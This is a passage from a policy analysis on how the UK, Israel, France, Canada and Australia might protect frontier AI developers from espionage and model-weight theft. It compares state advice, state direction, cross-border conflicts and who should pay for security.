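The largest companies can afford their own counterintelligence staff. OpenAI hired 22 people for counterintelligence jobs in 2026, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16, according to Revelio figures in Ma's article. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so OpenAI's 22 recruits would cost it $4.4 million to $11 million a year, far less than its models cost to train. But a five-person team at the same rates would cost AI21, which has 70 employees, up to $2.5 million a year. AI21 has also raised less than people thought, because it never completed a widely reported $300 million round, according to Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*.

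Developers also cannot immediately increase the supply of former spies by spending more money. Christopher Falkenberg, who runs a risk management firm, told Reuters that demand for them exceeds supply. Many come from government, so each one a developer hires may leave an agency with less expertise to share with everyone else.

The second premise has good evidence behind it. Constantin describes how OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works, an inconvenience the company is unlikely to impose without a reason.

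The known breaches are less encouraging. Linwei Ding took thousands of pages from Google, and OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the intruder in its staff forum. Both cases came before most of the hiring, so they are weak evidence about today's teams. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room is stronger evidence, because 13 months earlier the company had appointed an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to run its corporate security. OpenAI did find the device, which many companies would not have done. Hiring figures measure developers' effort, but there is no public figure for how many spies they catch.

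Senior executives may also lack the motivation to act on security concerns. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen by the time a security professional raises concerns. Jensen Huang, who temporarily lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive over the affair, told congressional leaders in December that he did not believe the Megaspeed executive was a spy, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). Ma reports that Nvidia's board did not think any secrets had been compromised. A security team that has only general advice will find it hard to overrule a chief executive's opinion of a friend, whether or not that opinion is right.

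Developers are quicker than the state, as the theft of the weights in one afternoon illustrates, but they still need its help. A former CIA officer on the payroll can recognise a typical approach by a foreign spy, but cannot know that a particular foreign service has just chosen one of the company's engineers. Nor can a company protect its staff everywhere they go. Stalking, for example, is a matter for the police, and prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data company.

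Advice is therefore enough for a developer that no foreign intelligence service has singled out, which may well be AI21's position now. DeepMind and SSI probably have been singled out, so they also need someone to tell them what the state knows.

### Whether the state should take charge

The opposite argument starts from the harm to everyone else:

1. A stolen model could hurt people who have never dealt with the developer.
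2. The developer will therefore spend less on security than the public needs.
3. Officials know which measures would close the gap.
4. Officials will use the power to order those measures only for security.

The first premise applies strongly to a model that can carry out cyber attacks, but only weakly to one whose weights are already public. It therefore doesn't justify directing every AI company, and a law that treated AI21 like DeepMind would waste time.

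If the first premise holds, the second is probably right too, but it does not by itself justify government orders. The state could instead pay for the extra security or make it a condition of a public contract. Eichensehr and Deeks want Congress to push companies and the US government to raise their defences, which is much less intrusive than having officials run a developer's security.

The agencies know how foreign intelligence services operate, but few of their staff have run a large AI cluster, and developers want to hire the people most likely to learn. Officials can also lose interest. According to IANS, the New York Times found that foreign spies were targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that the Trump administration had disbanded a strike force against technology theft. DiMolfetta reported that some executives already find American help one-sided.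 A developer that relied on the state to direct its security would be vulnerable if the responsible office closed.

Secrecy does more harm when officials give orders than when they give advice. Suppose an official orders a developer to stop using a supplier within 24 hours but cannot reveal why. The developer cannot tell whether the supplier is working for a foreign service or was merely careless, so it cannot propose a cheaper fix. If the official is wrong, only others with access to the secret evidence can find out. An adviser who is equally wrong does less damage because the developer can ignore the advice.

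Events in the US in 2026 cast doubt on the fourth premise. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

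The order was partly about a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards, and nobody had stolen the weights, but it shows how a government can use a security problem to decide who may use a model. Washington had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would make any company hesitate to refuse an official request. RUSI also points out that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

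Defenders of state direction can reply that this case involved one government using export law. A narrower law could let officials order a developer to isolate a machine or replace stolen passwords, but forbid them to take the weights, block customers or change how the model behaves. Each order could expire after a month, and a judge with a security clearance could see the evidence. With these limits, a power of direction seems reasonable for the few developers whose weights would be dangerous if stolen. Without these limits, the state might take control of a model to protect it from foreign governments.

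### When the owner or the weights are abroad

Most of the powers in the five-stage example work only inside the country that has them. The British state can advise DeepMind's staff in London, warn them about a recruiter and search their King's Cross offices for microphones. If the weights are in an American data centre, British officials have no power to enter it and inspect the machines.

Protecting the London office is still useful because an engineer there may be able to reach the weights from a laptop. A foreign service that recruits that engineer could do as much damage as one that breaks into the data centre. Britain can therefore protect one of the routes to the weights, but has to rely on Google and the US to protect the others.

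It may be unclear who should receive an order. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the accounts of DeepMind's British company show that other Alphabet companies employ its staff and charged it £1.01 billion for them in 2024. An order to the British company might not reach the people who could carry it out or the owner of the computers.

#### Conflicting orders

Suppose an intruder uses a London engineer's account to reach weights in the US, and the NCSC offers to examine the affected machine. Suppose also that the US government has just sent Google an order like the one it sent to Anthropic, barring all foreign nationals from the model. Google could probably send the NCSC a list of logins, but it could not let a British official examine the machine. DeepMind's own security staff in London might also have to stop investigating, unless they were American.

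The timing of reports could cause another conflict. Google has signed the EU's code of practice, so it would have five days to report a theft of model weights, but American investigators might want it to stay silent for a month so that the intruder does not learn of the investigation.

Israel has the same difficulty with SSI, which has offices in two countries. Israel can also lose a developer to a foreign buyer. In November 2026 Amazon confirmed that it was buying the Israeli AI company Decart, reportedly for more than $7.5 billion (Globes, *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition*, 2026). If Israel had spent public money on Decart's security, the sale would pass the benefit to an American company.

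SSI also shows how a foreign investor complicates the supplier stage. Nvidia provides SSI's chips and most of its money, and has seen some of its research. A spy with good access to Nvidia might learn about SSI's methods without approaching anyone in Tel Aviv. Even if the INCD advised SSI well, it might have no influence over security at Nvidia's headquarters in California.

Under Canada's disclosure rules, CSIS would need the minister's approval to tell Cohere that a spy was cultivating one of its researchers in Toronto, but it might not need approval if the researcher were a German citizen in Berlin.

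#### Local copies and advance agreements

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that the UK run frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". A local copy would help British hospitals and banks keep working during a dispute like the one in June.

A local copy of a model's weights would also give spies another target. If each site had a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of five sites would be 4.9%. The real figures are unknown, but spreading copies makes a model harder to switch off but easier to steal. A government that wants a local copy should have to show that the new site is as secure as the old one.

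Companies can promise to fight government orders in court, as Microsoft did in 2025 in case any government told it to suspend its European cloud services. But the June controls lasted only 19 days, less time than most court cases take to start.

The Surrey researchers also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other, because commercial contracts cannot bind a state. The same talks could cover espionage. The UK and US could agree in advance which agency would lead after an incident, which British staff could examine an American machine and how soon each country would tell the other about the incident. The UK, Canada and Australia could start from the Five Eyes alliance. France and Israel would have to rely on separate agreements with Washington.

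### Who pays

Every arrangement leaves the developer with most of the bill.

| Country | What the state pays for | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Warnings and incident advice; £2,500 of a £3,000 review for small firms | Nearly all its own security, and repairs |
| Israel | The hotline and its response team | Repairs, and the work needed to obey an order |
| France | Inquiries into recruits | Locks, badge readers and the work lost while recruits wait |
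| Canada | CSE's operators and tools | Lost computing time, unless CSE agrees otherwise |
| Australia | ASD's operators | Lost computing time, probably without compensation |

Public funding is small. The UK government will spend £90 million on cyber resilience over three years. If it divided this equally among the country's more than five million small businesses, each would get less than £6 a year.

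The indirect costs can be larger. If a developer's recruits together lost 80 months of work waiting for access to a French restricted zone, the loss would be about $1.5 million. This assumes pay of $222,000 a year, Revelio's median for DeepMind's staff in Western Europe. If a cluster of 10,000 chips sat idle for three days, for example during an Australian intervention, the cost would be almost the same.

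Eligibility for the British subsidy depends on staff numbers, which are a poor guide to need. A British company with SSI's 50 employees and $7 billion could apply for £2,500 of public money, while a struggling firm with 260 employees could not.

Splitting the cost by who benefits would be fairer. A developer should pay for security that protects its own business, and one that has raised billions can easily do so. The public has reason to contribute only when it wants more security than the business needs, such as an isolated network that slows down research. Nobody seems to have published the cost of protecting a cluster against a top-tier state, so no government can yet say how much it would have to pay.

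### The best fit in each country

#### United Kingdom

To protect Google DeepMind, the UK should concentrate on people and specific warnings. DeepMind can afford its own defences, and its parent company can talk to the NSA, which Lotz reported is already working with AI companies. British agencies can add what they know about foreign intelligence officers operating in London. The UK also needs an agreement with Washington about what happens after a theft. A British power to direct DeepMind would achieve little if its computers were abroad.

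The case for a narrow power of direction would be much stronger if Google kept the weights of an unreleased model in Britain, or if a British-owned developer reached the frontier. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The Surrey researchers think competing directly with the US and China is almost impossible. But if the group succeeded, no other government would have an obvious duty to protect the model.

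#### Israel

AI21 can manage with the INCD's hotline and ordinary advice, unless its remaining researchers produce something much more valuable. SSI needs more, because its Tel Aviv staff may know methods that are worth billions of dollars to a rival. Shin Bet would be the natural source of warnings about approaches to those staff, and the INCD could pass the warnings on if the company preferred to deal with a civilian agency.

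Israel's cyber bill is a poor fit for SSI because it would designate companies mainly by the service they provide. That could change quickly. In August, according to Globes, an investor expected SSI's first model within days. Selling access to a model online might make SSI a digital supplier that the INCD could direct. Israel would have a better reason to direct the company if it trained models in Israel. If all the weights are in the US, Israel should leave protecting the cluster to the Americans and protect the staff.

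#### France

Mistral suits the French scheme better than other AI developers would. It is based in France, and customers choose it partly because neither the US nor China governs it. A restricted zone would give it access to background checks that no private employer could carry out.

The zone should cover only the people who can access unreleased weights or the most valuable training code. Mistral publishes many of its other models, so screening everyone who works on them would protect very little. If good recruits went to California because of the two-month wait, France would need to decide faster or make the zone even smaller. A foreign takeover, or a large training cluster outside France, would put Mistral in much the same position as DeepMind.

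#### Canada

Cohere would benefit most from an agreement with CSE before anything goes wrong. Canada's arrangement leaves that decision to the company, and CSE could use its tools to watch for an intruder during the weeks before a theft. The government should first confirm that its designation order covers AI developers, and extend it if not. CSIS could also warn about approaches to staff.

The main uncertainty is how much of Cohere will stay in Canada. Once the deal closes, one of Aleph Alpha's founders is due to become chief research officer, and Heidelberg will be a research centre. If the most valuable work moves to Germany, German agencies will matter more than CSE, and the two governments will need to decide which of them responds when Cohere reports an intruder.

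#### Australia

None of the five developers is Australian, so Australia has less reason to design a special scheme. Its power to enter a network makes most sense for a shared data centre whose owner cannot or will not deal with an attack. Before using that power on an AI developer, Australia should set up a voluntary arrangement like Canada's, in which ASD's staff learn how the cluster works and agree with the developer in advance what they may copy.

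This would change if a large foreign developer trained its best model in Australia. Australian law would then reach the weights but not the owner's headquarters. ASD might have the legal power to enter the cluster while the only people who understood it were in California and asleep.
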